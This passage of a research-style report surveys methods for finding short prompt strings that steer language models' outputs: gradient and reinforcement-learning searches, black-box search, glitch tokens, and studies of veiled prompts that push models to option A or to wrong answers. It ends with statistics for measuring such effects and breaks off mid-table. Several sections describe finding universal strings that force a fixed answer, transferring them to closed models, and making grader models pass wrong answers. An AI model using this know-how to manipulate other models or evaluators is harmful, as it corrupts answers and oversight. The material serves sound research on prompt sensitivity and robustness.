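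RLPrompt's strings are mostly gibberish too. One of its strings for rewriting reviews contains "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Deng and colleagues also ran a version limited to GPT-2's 20 most likely tokens at each point. It produced readable strings such as "I love my life (", but these scored 46 to 47 on the rewriting task, compared with 59 to 63 for the unrestricted strings.

The best of the three handwritten prompts scored 62, almost as high as the best gibberish at 63, so gibberish isn't necessarily better than language. But the handwritten prompts were much longer than the searched strings, which had only five tokens for each direction of the rewrite. With so few tokens, requiring each one to follow naturally from the last excludes many useful combinations.

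Sometimes the search leads to a word that a person might have guessed. Deng and colleagues noticed that emphatic words kept appearing in the strings for judging reviews, so they tested some of those words on their own. "Absolutely" gave RoBERTa-large 91.7% accuracy on the film reviews, close to the 92.5% average for the five-token strings found by search. Repeating the word lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy to 89.2% and GPT-2-large's from 87.8% to 72.3%.

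The strings also worked to some extent on models other than the one used in the search. Strings found on small models often worked as well or better on larger ones, while those found on large models lost much of their effect on small ones. It might therefore be possible to use a small open model to find strings that work on a closed one, though the evidence comes from models from 2019 or earlier.

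### Searching from outputs alone

Black-box search uses only the target model's replies. Batorski and colleagues had a second language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write 24 system prompts. A filter discarded prompts containing task-related words, and the target model answered a set of questions using each remaining prompt. The program kept the five highest-scoring prompts and gave them to Qwen, which wrote 24 variations. After three rounds, the program retested the best prompts on separate validation questions and selected the highest-scoring one.

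Each round used new questions plus a sample of the old ones, so that the search wouldn't select prompts that worked only on one small set. The search considered roughly 100 prompts in total and ran on a single high-end graphics card. Its strings read as ordinary language because a language model wrote them, but they are usually longer than those from AutoPrompt or RLPrompt.

A search for a "Yes" string using this method would have to filter out words such as "yes" and "agree". Otherwise the writing model could simply propose "Always answer yes", which is a plain instruction. Shin and colleagues had a similar concern in their tests of factual knowledge, so they excluded proper nouns and any correct answers found in the training data from their strings, to prevent the search from simply inserting the answers.

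Small improvements are hard to detect from replies alone. At a logit gap of −8, a program with access to the probabilities can measure a two-point push as a large gain in J. But a program that samples ten replies per prompt will almost certainly get no "Yes" even after the push, so it can't distinguish the better string from the worse one. Black-box search therefore works best on questions where the target already appears some of the time.

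AutoPrompt dates from 2020, RLPrompt from 2022, and greedy coordinate gradient, the refinement of AutoPrompt that Bhargava and colleagues used, from 2023. Much of the field has moved from gradient-based trigger tokens to methods in which a language model drives the search. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) attributes this shift to the amount of computation that gradients require and the difficulty of understanding why an unreadable trigger works.

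Those reasons matter most to people who want a better prompt for a product. Gradient-guided swaps are still the natural choice for studying very short or meaningless strings on an open-weight model, because a language model asked to write prompts will mostly produce readable ones.

### One prompt or many

A string for a single prompt has to push only one logit gap past zero, while a universal string has to do so on nearly every prompt. Suppose one in every 1,000 three-token strings flips any given question to "Yes", and that success on one question is independent of success on another. Then 125 billion strings would flip the first question, but only about 125 would flip all four questions in a particular set, and probably none would flip all five in a set of five.

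Real questions aren't independent in this way. A string that moves the hidden state toward "Yes" on one question probably does something similar on related questions, which makes universal strings possible. But a string can also help on one question and hurt on another. In the worked example, "maybe" had an estimated gain of 0.6 on the laundry question and a loss of 1.0 on the shelf question, so a search over both would reject it, although a search over the laundry question alone could have used it. Each additional prompt removes more candidates and adds another run of the model to every test.

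Bhargava and colleagues fitted a new string to every pair of text and target, while Shin and colleagues used the same string for all examples in a task, as did Deng and colleagues in their classification tests. Batorski and colleagues found that sharing one prompt across seven benchmarks gave a lower average score than using a separate prompt for each on three of four models, and about the same score on the fourth.

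Some evidence suggests that universal strings that push a model toward a fixed answer are easier to find than strings that improve accuracy. When one label dominated the training data, Shin and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's strings often just made that label more likely. Deng and colleagues warn that rewarding the correct label's probability can produce strings that favour a single class whatever the input, and they added a bonus for correct answers to prevent this. Both groups wanted accurate answers, so they treated this behaviour as a fault, but it is the goal for someone who wants "Yes" whatever the question. Such a string can still score well only because of the particular prompts used in the search, so it needs testing on held-out prompts.

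### Glitch tokens

A search for control strings also uncovered tokens that some models could hardly process. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins found them in January 2023 while looking for prompts that would make GPT-2 and similar models produce a chosen completion. Their program adjusted the prompt's embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens. It moved the embeddings in small steps that made the completion more likely, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

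This approach works better if tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", "EStreamFrame" and "embedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". Other models responded to such tokens, now called glitch tokens, with evasions, insults or unrelated words.

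Rumbelow and Watkins measured the problem by showing three models a few examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied | Ordinary words copied | Random letters and digits copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

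The models copied random strings about as well as words (last column), so a lack of meaning wasn't the problem. The best explanation is that the glitch tokens were in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Developers build a vocabulary from strings that are frequent in a large collection of text. That collection apparently contained many Reddit usernames, game logs and fragments of shop websites, which the developers then largely left out of the training data. The model therefore had an embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" but little or no training on it. Random letters and digits are easier to copy because the model reads them as several short, familiar tokens.

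The strings kept appearing in the cluster search because of where their embeddings lie. In GPT-J, glitch tokens are about 0.06 from the centre of the whole vocabulary, while the average token is about 1.0 away. Two ordinary tokens in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so a token at the centre is closer to both than they are to each other. A program that adjusts embeddings freely and then picks the nearest real token can therefore easily pick a glitch token. In GPT2-xl, however, the glitch tokens are among the furthest from the centre. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that little-used embeddings stay near their random starting values, which may differ between models, but they hadn't tested this.

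Glitch tokens make poor control tokens because their effects are erratic. The same prompt containing one could produce different completions even at temperature zero, and by mid-February 2023 glitch tokens no longer disrupted ChatGPT. The gibberish that AutoPrompt and RLPrompt find consists mostly of familiar tokens in an unusual order. Anyone searching for a string that works on more than one model has good reason to exclude glitch tokens from the candidates.

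## How strongly do short strings steer chat models' formats and yes/no answers?

The size of the effect depends mostly on the target behavior. Batorski and colleagues used system prompts that never stated their goal to get one model to choose option A on nearly every multiple-choice question, but similar prompts did little to make it answer with prime numbers. Small edits made without a search, such as adding a space or the word "right?", can shift a result by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to about 50 points.

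### Irrelevant prompts against direct instructions

In *Spurious Prompts*, published in May 2026, Batorski and colleagues tested four chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-27B, where B stands for billion parameters. They searched for prompts using each benchmark's official training questions, then scored the prompts they selected on its test questions. If a benchmark had no training set, they held out a fixed 20% of its questions for testing. The models used greedy decoding, and each score for an irrelevant prompt is the average of three runs.

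The search targeted prompts of 45 to 180 words, which is long for control strings, so the results are weak evidence about very short ones. Bhargava and colleagues' strings, by comparison, had at most ten tokens.

For each target, they also tried a direct instruction, such as "Always pick an even number". Three of the targets applied to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with numerical answers. The table shows the percentage of replies that met each target.

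| Model | Even: direct | Even: irrelevant | Prime: direct | Prime: irrelevant | Below 10: direct | Below 10: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.8 | 75.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 21.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.5 | 68.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 77.9 | 72.6 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 15.4 | 78.0 | 18.3 |

Direct instructions did better than the irrelevant prompts in six of the twelve comparisons, although Batorski and colleagues describe them as "usually weaker" on these targets. For every target, the irrelevant prompts did better on the two smaller models and the direct instructions did better on the two larger ones. On Qwen3.5-27B, the direct instructions scored 21 to 60 percentage points higher.

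The comparison lacks a baseline for how often answers are even, prime or small without steering. The irrelevant prompts for primes scored between 14.4% and 15.4% on all four models, although the models differ greatly in size and skill. The simplest explanation is that about 15% of ordinary answers are prime and the prompts had almost no effect. The scores for even numbers, 69% to 75%, may also be close to the unsteered rate, since many GSM8K answers are even anyway.

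### Option A and wrong answers

The results for option A are much stronger.

| Model | GPQA: direct | GPQA: irrelevant | OpenBookQA: direct | OpenBookQA: irrelevant | MMLU-Pro: direct | MMLU-Pro: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1 | 68.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 28.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 35.2 | 81.5 | 51.5 | 70.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 71.1 | 69.7 | 24.4 | 73.7 | 35.9 | 58.0 |
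| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.0 | 99.0 |

GPQA (graduate-level science) and OpenBookQA (elementary science) have four options per question, so random guessing would pick A 25% of the time. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, has up to ten options. With every irrelevant prompt, models picked A far more often than chance, although small models may favour A to begin with. They picked A more often with the irrelevant prompts than with the direct instruction in ten of the twelve comparisons, and less often by under 1.5 points in the other two. When told to always pick the first answer, OLMo-3-7B did so on only 24% of OpenBookQA questions, about the same as chance.

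Batorski and colleagues also tried to make models answer incorrectly. Here the unsteered error rate is easier to estimate, because they also measured accuracy under seven general-purpose prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B got 4% to 8% of OpenBookQA questions wrong under those prompts, but 81% under the irrelevant prompt and 92% under the instruction "Pick the most incorrect answer", so both clearly steered it. On MMLU-Pro, however, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 71% to 81% of questions wrong under the general-purpose prompts, so its 78% error rate under the irrelevant prompt is not evidence of steering.

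Direct instructions produced more wrong answers in five of the twelve comparisons. Of those five, the gap was largest on OpenBookQA with OLMo-3-7B, 87% versus 46%.

### How irrelevant were the prompts?

The prompts for these targets contain hints, because Batorski and colleagues told the model writing the prompts what each target was and asked it to suggest the target without stating it. One prompt for option A describes a cave where only the first breath makes a visible cloud. It adds that when someone offers a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". A prompt for even numbers asks for an ending with "the stability of a matched pair". A person who knew the target could easily see the connection.

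To check that the prompts were irrelevant, the researchers compared them with descriptions of the benchmarks and found the two about as dissimilar as random text. This comparison can't detect a hint about the target, because even "choose the first option" has nothing to do with science or mathematics. The option A results are therefore better evidence that a long, veiled instruction can outperform a direct one-sentence command. The researchers tried only one direct wording per target, and a longer or more emphatic one might have done better.

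They also tested gibberish on GPQA. They searched for prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were meaningless, with up to about 20 ordinary English words plus a readable rule for formatting the answer. With these prompts, the models chose option A 38% to 63% of the time, compared with 64% to nearly 100% with the readable prompts. The gibberish still contained hints, since the published example for option A includes the words "is the fixed gate".

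With gibberish prompts aimed at wrong answers, the two smallest models got 82% and 83% of the questions wrong. They got at most 73% and 76% wrong with the general-purpose prompts, so the gibberish probably had some effect. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% wrong, which is within its usual range. Most of the GPQA percentages are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of about 90 questions, so a difference of three or four points could come from three or four questions.

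Some plain formatting rules in the prompts may have had a stronger effect than the imagery. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of GSM8K math problems with a prompt found for GSM8K, but only 14% with one found for MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The published prompts for other multiple-choice benchmarks tell the model to end with only an option letter. If the MedQA prompt did the same, it would have ruined the GSM8K answers, which needed to be numbers.

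### Asking for an exact word or format

A plain instruction remains a strong way to get a specific format. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared written instructions with activation steering, which adds a computed vector to the model's internal activations. Some targets were general, such as writing more redundantly, while others specified exact text, such as including "(i.e.," or the word "hooray". Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it met the target.

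A common form of activation steering could shift Gemma-2-9B's general style but could not make it produce particular characters. On the general style targets, this method scored 3.12 and a written instruction scored 2.53. On exact text in the language-style category, the method scored 0.14, the same as no steering, while the instruction scored 2.85.

Instructions didn't always work either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.89 on the exact style targets with an instruction alone, and 2.86 when Xu and colleagues added three examples. They tested only direct requests, so their scores offer a point of comparison for irrelevant strings but don't measure the effect of those strings.

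### Small edits without a search

The experiments so far used prompts that someone chose because they worked, so the typical effect of unselected prompts should be smaller. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) made fixed edits to prompts for 11 tasks, mostly classification, such as judging whether a review was positive. They used 11,000 questions, greedy decoding and four models that are now old: the version of GPT-3.5 then behind ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2.

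Adding one space to the start or end of the prompt changed over 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, or about 5%. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the start and 78.4% with it at the end. The larger drop is a net loss of about 22 correct answers, so almost all the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Adding "Hello" or "Thank you" lowered accuracy to 78.0%. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so the edits may not have caused all of these changes.

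The Llama software removed extra spaces before the text reached the model, so that edit had no effect there. Anyone testing a control string made of spaces or line breaks has to check that this step doesn't remove it.

Requests for a particular output format had larger effects. Changing the format changed at least 10% of answers, and accuracy fell for some formats.

| Requested format | ChatGPT accuracy | Llama-2-70B accuracy |
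|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| Python list | 78.6% | 65.0% |
| JSON | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| YAML | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| XML | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| CSV | 73.2% | 63.9% |

No single format was best for every model. Asking for JSON gave Llama-2-70B its highest accuracy but made ChatGPT slightly less accurate than specifying no format. Salinas and Morstatter also found that ChatGPT's JSON output setting gave 73.2% accuracy, about five points lower than asking for JSON in the prompt.

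Smaller models were generally more sensitive to these strings. Promising a $10 tip raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41.8% to 52.6%, while saying there would be no tip lowered it to 35.3%. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.3% with every version of the tip sentence.

FormatSpread, a method from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), measures how much a prompt's layout alone affects accuracy. It samples equivalent layouts of the same prompt, varying details such as separators, spacing and capitalization, and reports the range from the lowest accuracy to the highest. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the range for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 percentage points. That figure compares the best and worst layouts on an extreme task, so a typical layout change has a much smaller effect.

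Changing the labels on options can also affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' moral judgements. They conclude that the way options were presented distorted earlier findings about models' moral preferences, so those findings don't hold up.

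### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring methods. They rewrote the instructions for six benchmarks in 12 ways and tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the results both with traditional automatic methods and with a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer.

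The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the option labels as the next token and takes the most likely label as the answer, without reading a reply. If the prompt's wording leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the method measures these probabilities before the model reaches the label. The choice then depends on tiny differences in probability and can be wrong even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly.

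On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, it was about half a point. The ranking of models also varied less between wordings, with the average rank correlation for the four open-weight models rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

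Traditional scoring works if it is careful enough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognised equivalent forms of the same expression, and the results varied about as little across wordings as the judge's did.

However, individual answers can change even when accuracy is stable. Human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a hard set of science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of minimal sensitivity, which is reasonable for average accuracy, but small changes in wording still mattered for many individual questions.

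They did not rerun FormatSpread, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point range came from scoring. They also tested ordinary rewordings, so their results don't set an upper limit on the effect of a searched string. Still, a steering experiment can have the same scoring problem. If a string makes a model write "I'd go with Luna" instead of "Yes", a program that looks for "Yes" will record a drop in agreement that didn't happen.

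### Does a model already lean toward "yes" or "no"?

The effect of a control string for "Yes" combines with any preference the model already has for one answer. To measure that preference, researchers can ask opposite questions, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. In an experiment with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change a model's decision about the same action. People did not show this bias. According to 404 Media, the researchers suspect that companies introduce or strengthen the bias when they train models to behave as good chatbots.

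A model may lean toward "no" because it favours the word "No", the option printed last, or rejecting a proposal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible causes by asking about 20 moral dilemmas in many forms. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations.

Huang's basic measure, d, is the probability of endorsing an action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" does. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, one that always says "no" scores −1, and a consistent one scores 0. Huang measured d with "Yes" printed first and again with "No" printed first:

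preference for a word = ½ × (d with "Yes" first + d with "No" first)

preference for a position = ½ × (d with "Yes" first − d with "No" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91 when "Yes" came first. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "No" and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. With "No" first, these figures imply a score of −0.49, so printing the options in the opposite order removed almost half of the apparent bias. (The −0.91 rests on fewer usable replies than planned.)

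To test for a preference for approval itself, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant approval. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off strongly preferred the affirmative verdict (+0.42), though it scored only −0.08 in the ordinary yes/no test. One possible explanation is that a preference for approval and a preference for the word "No" cancelled out in the ordinary test. If so, a string that weakened only one of them could make the model look biased there when it hadn't before.

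The bias also depended on how undecided a model was. Huang had the models rate each action on a scale, which gave a measure θ of their preference between −1 and +1, and then fitted

P(endorse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here m is the push from the wording, s is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes, and the sign of m depends on which of the two wordings the prompt uses. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a model with no initial leaning (θ = 0) endorses the action 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. At a θ of 0.8, it endorses the action more than 99.7% of the time under both. As with the logit gap, a push matters most when the two answers start out about equally likely.

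### Does the bias favour the word "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human habit of agreeing with survey questions. Braun took questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and rewrote them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models gave more negative verdicts after the change, with increases of 15 to 41 percentage points based on 3,394 questions. Part of the increase may come from the order of the answers, since "Valid" or its equivalent always came first in the original questions.

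Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five models answered "no" to questions asking whether they disagreed more often than they had answered "Void" to the originals. But "no" to a "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so "Void" is the wrong baseline. A fairer test is to add up the percentages of "no" answers on the "agree" and "disagree" versions, which should total 100% for a consistent model.

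| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Four models' totals are well under 100%, so they answered "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both. GPT-4o's answers were nearly consistent. Braun's data therefore support a shift toward negative verdicts when a question changes to a yes/no format, but not a general preference for the word "no". The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

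Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to give negative answers when they didn't know enough to answer. Supplying relevant context or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced this tendency. A string that seems to push a model toward "no" may therefore have a larger effect on obscure questions than on familiar ones.

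The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces the bias. Song and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. In Huang's experiments, actual reasoning reduced the largest biases, moving Sonnet 4.5's 0.70 closer to zero. A preference for a word or verdict still remained in some models. The difference between the studies may come from the questions, since one experiment concerns factual knowledge and the other moral dilemmas, or from how much reasoning took place. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls.

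### One word at the end of a question

Parikh's experiments give the clearest measure of how far a short string can move a current model's yes/no answers. The effects of "right?" and "maybe?" differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 59% of the time when asked "Should I go with Luna?" but only 8% of the time when asked "I should go with Luna, right?"

With "Is Luna the better choice?" as the plain question, "right?" lowered Haiku 4.5's agreement from 24% to 4%. This 20-point drop is smaller than the 51-point one partly because the model had less agreement to lose. In log-odds, the drops are about 2.0 and 2.8. When the prompt listed both names, the model agreed only 2% of the time even without "right?", so the word could hardly lower agreement further. These figures are averages over 20 decisions, so they only roughly indicate the shift in any one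 logit gap.

"Right?" raises agreement in some models and lowers it in others. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Five of the six model families Parikh followed over time showed a similar change from older to newer releases. DeepSeek's models did not, and one of them agreed 21 points more often with "right?". The trend also depends on the baseline, since older models also agreed less with "right?" than with "Should I go with Luna?".

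The difference between "maybe?" and "right?" is more consistent, with "maybe?" drawing more agreement in 103 of the 106 models under both of those wordings. The difference in meaning may partly explain this, since a model can reasonably agree that either option might be better.

Models seem to say "yes" less often to "right?" because of the form of the sentence more than because it reveals what the user wants to hear. If the revealed preference caused the drop, other signs of that preference should also lower agreement. Parikh tested this with "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which instead raised agreement by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" gave similar results to "right?".

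This sensitivity appears to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Parikh tested versions of four open models from before and after that training. None of the base models showed a clear difference between "maybe?" and "right?", but all four finished models did, with gaps of 10 to 28 points. This fits Cheung and colleagues' suggestion that later training introduces yes/no biases, although the two studies measured different things.

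Short strings can also make grader models, which judge other models' answers, output "yes" for wrong answers more often. Further training lowers this rate.

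## How is the effect counted over many sampled completions?

The same string can look strong or weak depending on what the experimenter measures. The shift in logit gap is the gap with the string minus the gap without it, at the position where the answer begins. The shift in first-token probability is the same subtraction for P(Yes). Both require access to the model's scores, while the share of prompts flipped and the rate difference require only the replies. A prompt flips if its answer changes to the target when the experimenter adds the string. The rate difference is the share of completions that show the target with the string minus the share without it.

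Here are four made-up prompts on which the measures disagree. The model always replies with just "Yes" or "No".

| Gap without → with | Shift in gap | P(Yes) without → with, at temperature 1 | Shift in P(Yes), in points | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 → −5 | +3.0 | 0.03% → 0.7% | +0.6 | stays No |
| −3 → −0.5 | +2.5 | 4.7% → 37.8% | +33.0 | stays No |
| −0.2 → +0.2 | +0.4 | 45.0% → 55.0% | +10.0 | No → Yes |
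| +0.5 → −0.5 | −1.0 | 62.2% → 37.8% | −24.5 | Yes → No |
| Average | +1.2 | 28.0% → 32.8% | +4.8 | 25% Yes → 25% Yes |

On average, the string adds 1.2 points to the gap, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 3.4. The average probability of "Yes" rises by only 4.8 percentage points, partly because the largest shift was on a prompt where "Yes" was almost impossible. Under greedy decoding, one of the four prompts flips to "Yes" and another to "No", so the overall yes rate stays the same. The prompt that flips to "Yes" had the smallest shift.

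The shift in gap is the best measure of how strongly a string steers the answer, because it doesn't level off when one answer is nearly certain. The rate difference is closest to what a user would notice. When every reply is a single word, the rate difference also estimates the average shift in first-token probability, with some sampling noise. The share of flips is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on how many prompts started near the boundary. Anyone who reports it should also report how many prompts moved the other way.

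Flips can also happen by chance if the experimenter takes the majority answer from several completions. Suppose a string has no effect and the model says "Yes" to a question half the time. With ten completions per condition and six needed for a majority, there is a 23% chance that the prompt appears to flip to "Yes". Running the plain prompts twice shows how many flips to expect by chance.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

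A first-token score can be misleading when the reply opens with other words. If the first token is "Yes" 2% of the time, "No" 1% of the time and "That" otherwise, comparing only the two answer words gives "Yes" a probability of 67%, although the full replies could favour either answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested how often first-token scores disagree with the written answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using greedy decoding, and asked each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. They scored each reply twice, once by the most likely option letter at the start and once by a classifier that read the whole reply.

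On 414 survey questions about public issues, the answer scored from the first token differed from the written answer 66% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13% of the time for Llama-2-70B. Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches, but not all. On the MMLU exam questions, the two scores for Llama-2-7B differed 51% of the time, and its accuracy was 41.0% by the written answers but 34.9% by the first token. For one Mistral model, the scores differed on 15% of questions, but accuracy was nearly the same either way (52.0% and 51.2%). Two scoring methods can therefore give similar averages but different results for which prompts flipped.

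One of Wang and colleagues' prompts acted much like an accidental control string. It showed the answer format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With this example, C had the highest first-token score for Llama-2-70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options, so looking only at first tokens would have greatly overestimated the effect on the model's answers. When they changed the ending to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers shifted toward A and B, so the format example did have some effect on what the model wrote.

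Later work supports this. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token scores. The two were about equally robust only for the one tested model where they usually agreed. Hua and colleagues (2025) similarly found that Gemma-2-9B's accuracy varied far more under probability scoring than with a judge that read the replies. All these models are fairly old, and the mismatch rates may be quite different in current ones.

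If the model reasons before it answers, the gap at the answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so one measurement per prompt is no longer enough.

When the answer comes first in the reply, first-token probabilities avoid the randomness of sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them for this reason on questions that need no written reasoning. This is compatible with the warnings in *My Answer is C* if researchers first check the scores against written replies, both with and without the string, since a string can change how the reply opens. If the two scores agree in both conditions, the first-token score is a precise substitute for sampling that takes less compute.

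### Refusals, hedges and unreadable answers

A model can also decline a yes/no question, hedge, or write something the extractor can't read. Leaving such replies out of the count can create an effect that isn't there. Suppose 100 completions without the string contain 42 "Yes", 48 "No" and 10 refusals, and 100 with the string contain 42 "Yes", 28 "No" and 30 refusals. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the yes rate appears to rise from 47% to 60%, even though the number of "Yes" replies hasn't changed.

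It is safer to divide by all completions and report separate rates for "Yes", "No", hedges, refusals and unreadable replies. In this example, doing so correctly shows that the string changed the refusal rate by 20 points and left the "Yes" rate the same. First-token scores can hide such a change completely. For example, Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but a first-token score still assigns an answer to each one.

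Researchers must set the rules for counting hedges before they look at the results. "It depends, but probably yes" could count as a "Yes" or a hedge, and either choice is defensible if the same rule applies with and without the string. Jain and colleagues found replies in which a model said it had no opinions and then gave one, and these need a rule too.

Unreadable replies may contain a clear answer that the extractor missed. The simplest way to handle them is to calculate the result twice, counting them all as "Yes" in one condition and none as "Yes" in the other, then the reverse. If "Yes" rises from 42% to 55% and the unreadable share is 3% without the string and 5% with it, the true rise is between 10 and 18 points, before any sampling error. If that range is too wide, the extractor needs improvement. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on survey questions, simple string matching agreed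 with human labels 55% of the time, while a classifier trained on about 1,000 labelled replies agreed 99% of the time. A person checking the labels should see replies from both conditions without knowing which is which.

### The paired design

To estimate the rate difference, the experimenter needs n prompts that represent the questions of interest and were not used to find the string. The model answers each prompt K times with the string and K times without it. The model version, system instructions, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting stay fixed. Sending the two kinds of request in random order also helps, so that any change on the provider's side affects both equally.

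For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the share of "Yes" completions without the string from the share with it. The average of these n differences is the rate difference. Some questions get more "Yes" answers than others with or without the string, and subtracting within each prompt removes much of that variation.

Two kinds of variation remain. The string's true effect differs from prompt to prompt, and the variance of these true effects is σ_B². Each completion is also a random draw. If a prompt's true yes rate is q without the string and r with it, one completion from each condition gives a difference with sampling variance q(1 − q) + r(1 − r). The average of this over all prompts is σ_W², which can't be larger than 0.5. The variance of the estimated rate difference is then

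Var = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nK)

and its square root is the standard error. More completions per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. Miller derives an equivalent formula for comparing two models, with ω² in place of σ_B² and a separate sampling variance for each model. Adding up those two variances gives σ_W².

The standard error is the standard deviation of the n differences divided by √n, so computing it doesn't require knowing σ_B² or σ_W². The separate values are useful for planning the next experiment. To estimate σ_W², the experimenter calculates p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1) for each prompt in each condition, where p is the observed share of "Yes", then adds the two conditions and averages over prompts. Subtracting σ_W²/K from the variance of the differences gives an estimate of σ_B². Both estimates require a K of at least 2.

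### A worked example

Suppose 200 prompts with ten completions per condition show "Yes" rising from 42% to 55%, with σ_B² = 0.09 and σ_W² = 0.30. Then

Var = 0.09/200 + 0.30/2,000 = 0.00045 + 0.00015 = 0.0006

and the standard error is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the rise is 13 points with an interval from about 8 to 18.

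A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 completions in each condition as 2,000 independent observations. This gives a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58/2,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/2,000), or 0.016, which is a third too small. Here the string has a clear effect under either calculation. But an observed rise of 4 points would have appeared to be 2.6 standard errors from zero when it was only 1.6.

The wrong calculation would be even further off without pairing. If the experimenter had used one set of 200 prompts with the string and a different set without it, the correct standard error would have been about 0.033. Pairing reduces it to 0.024 without requiring more completions.

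The table compares five designs with the same variances. The last column uses Miller's power formula to give the smallest true effect that each design would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

| Prompts | Completions per prompt and condition | Total completions | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.044 | 12.4 points |
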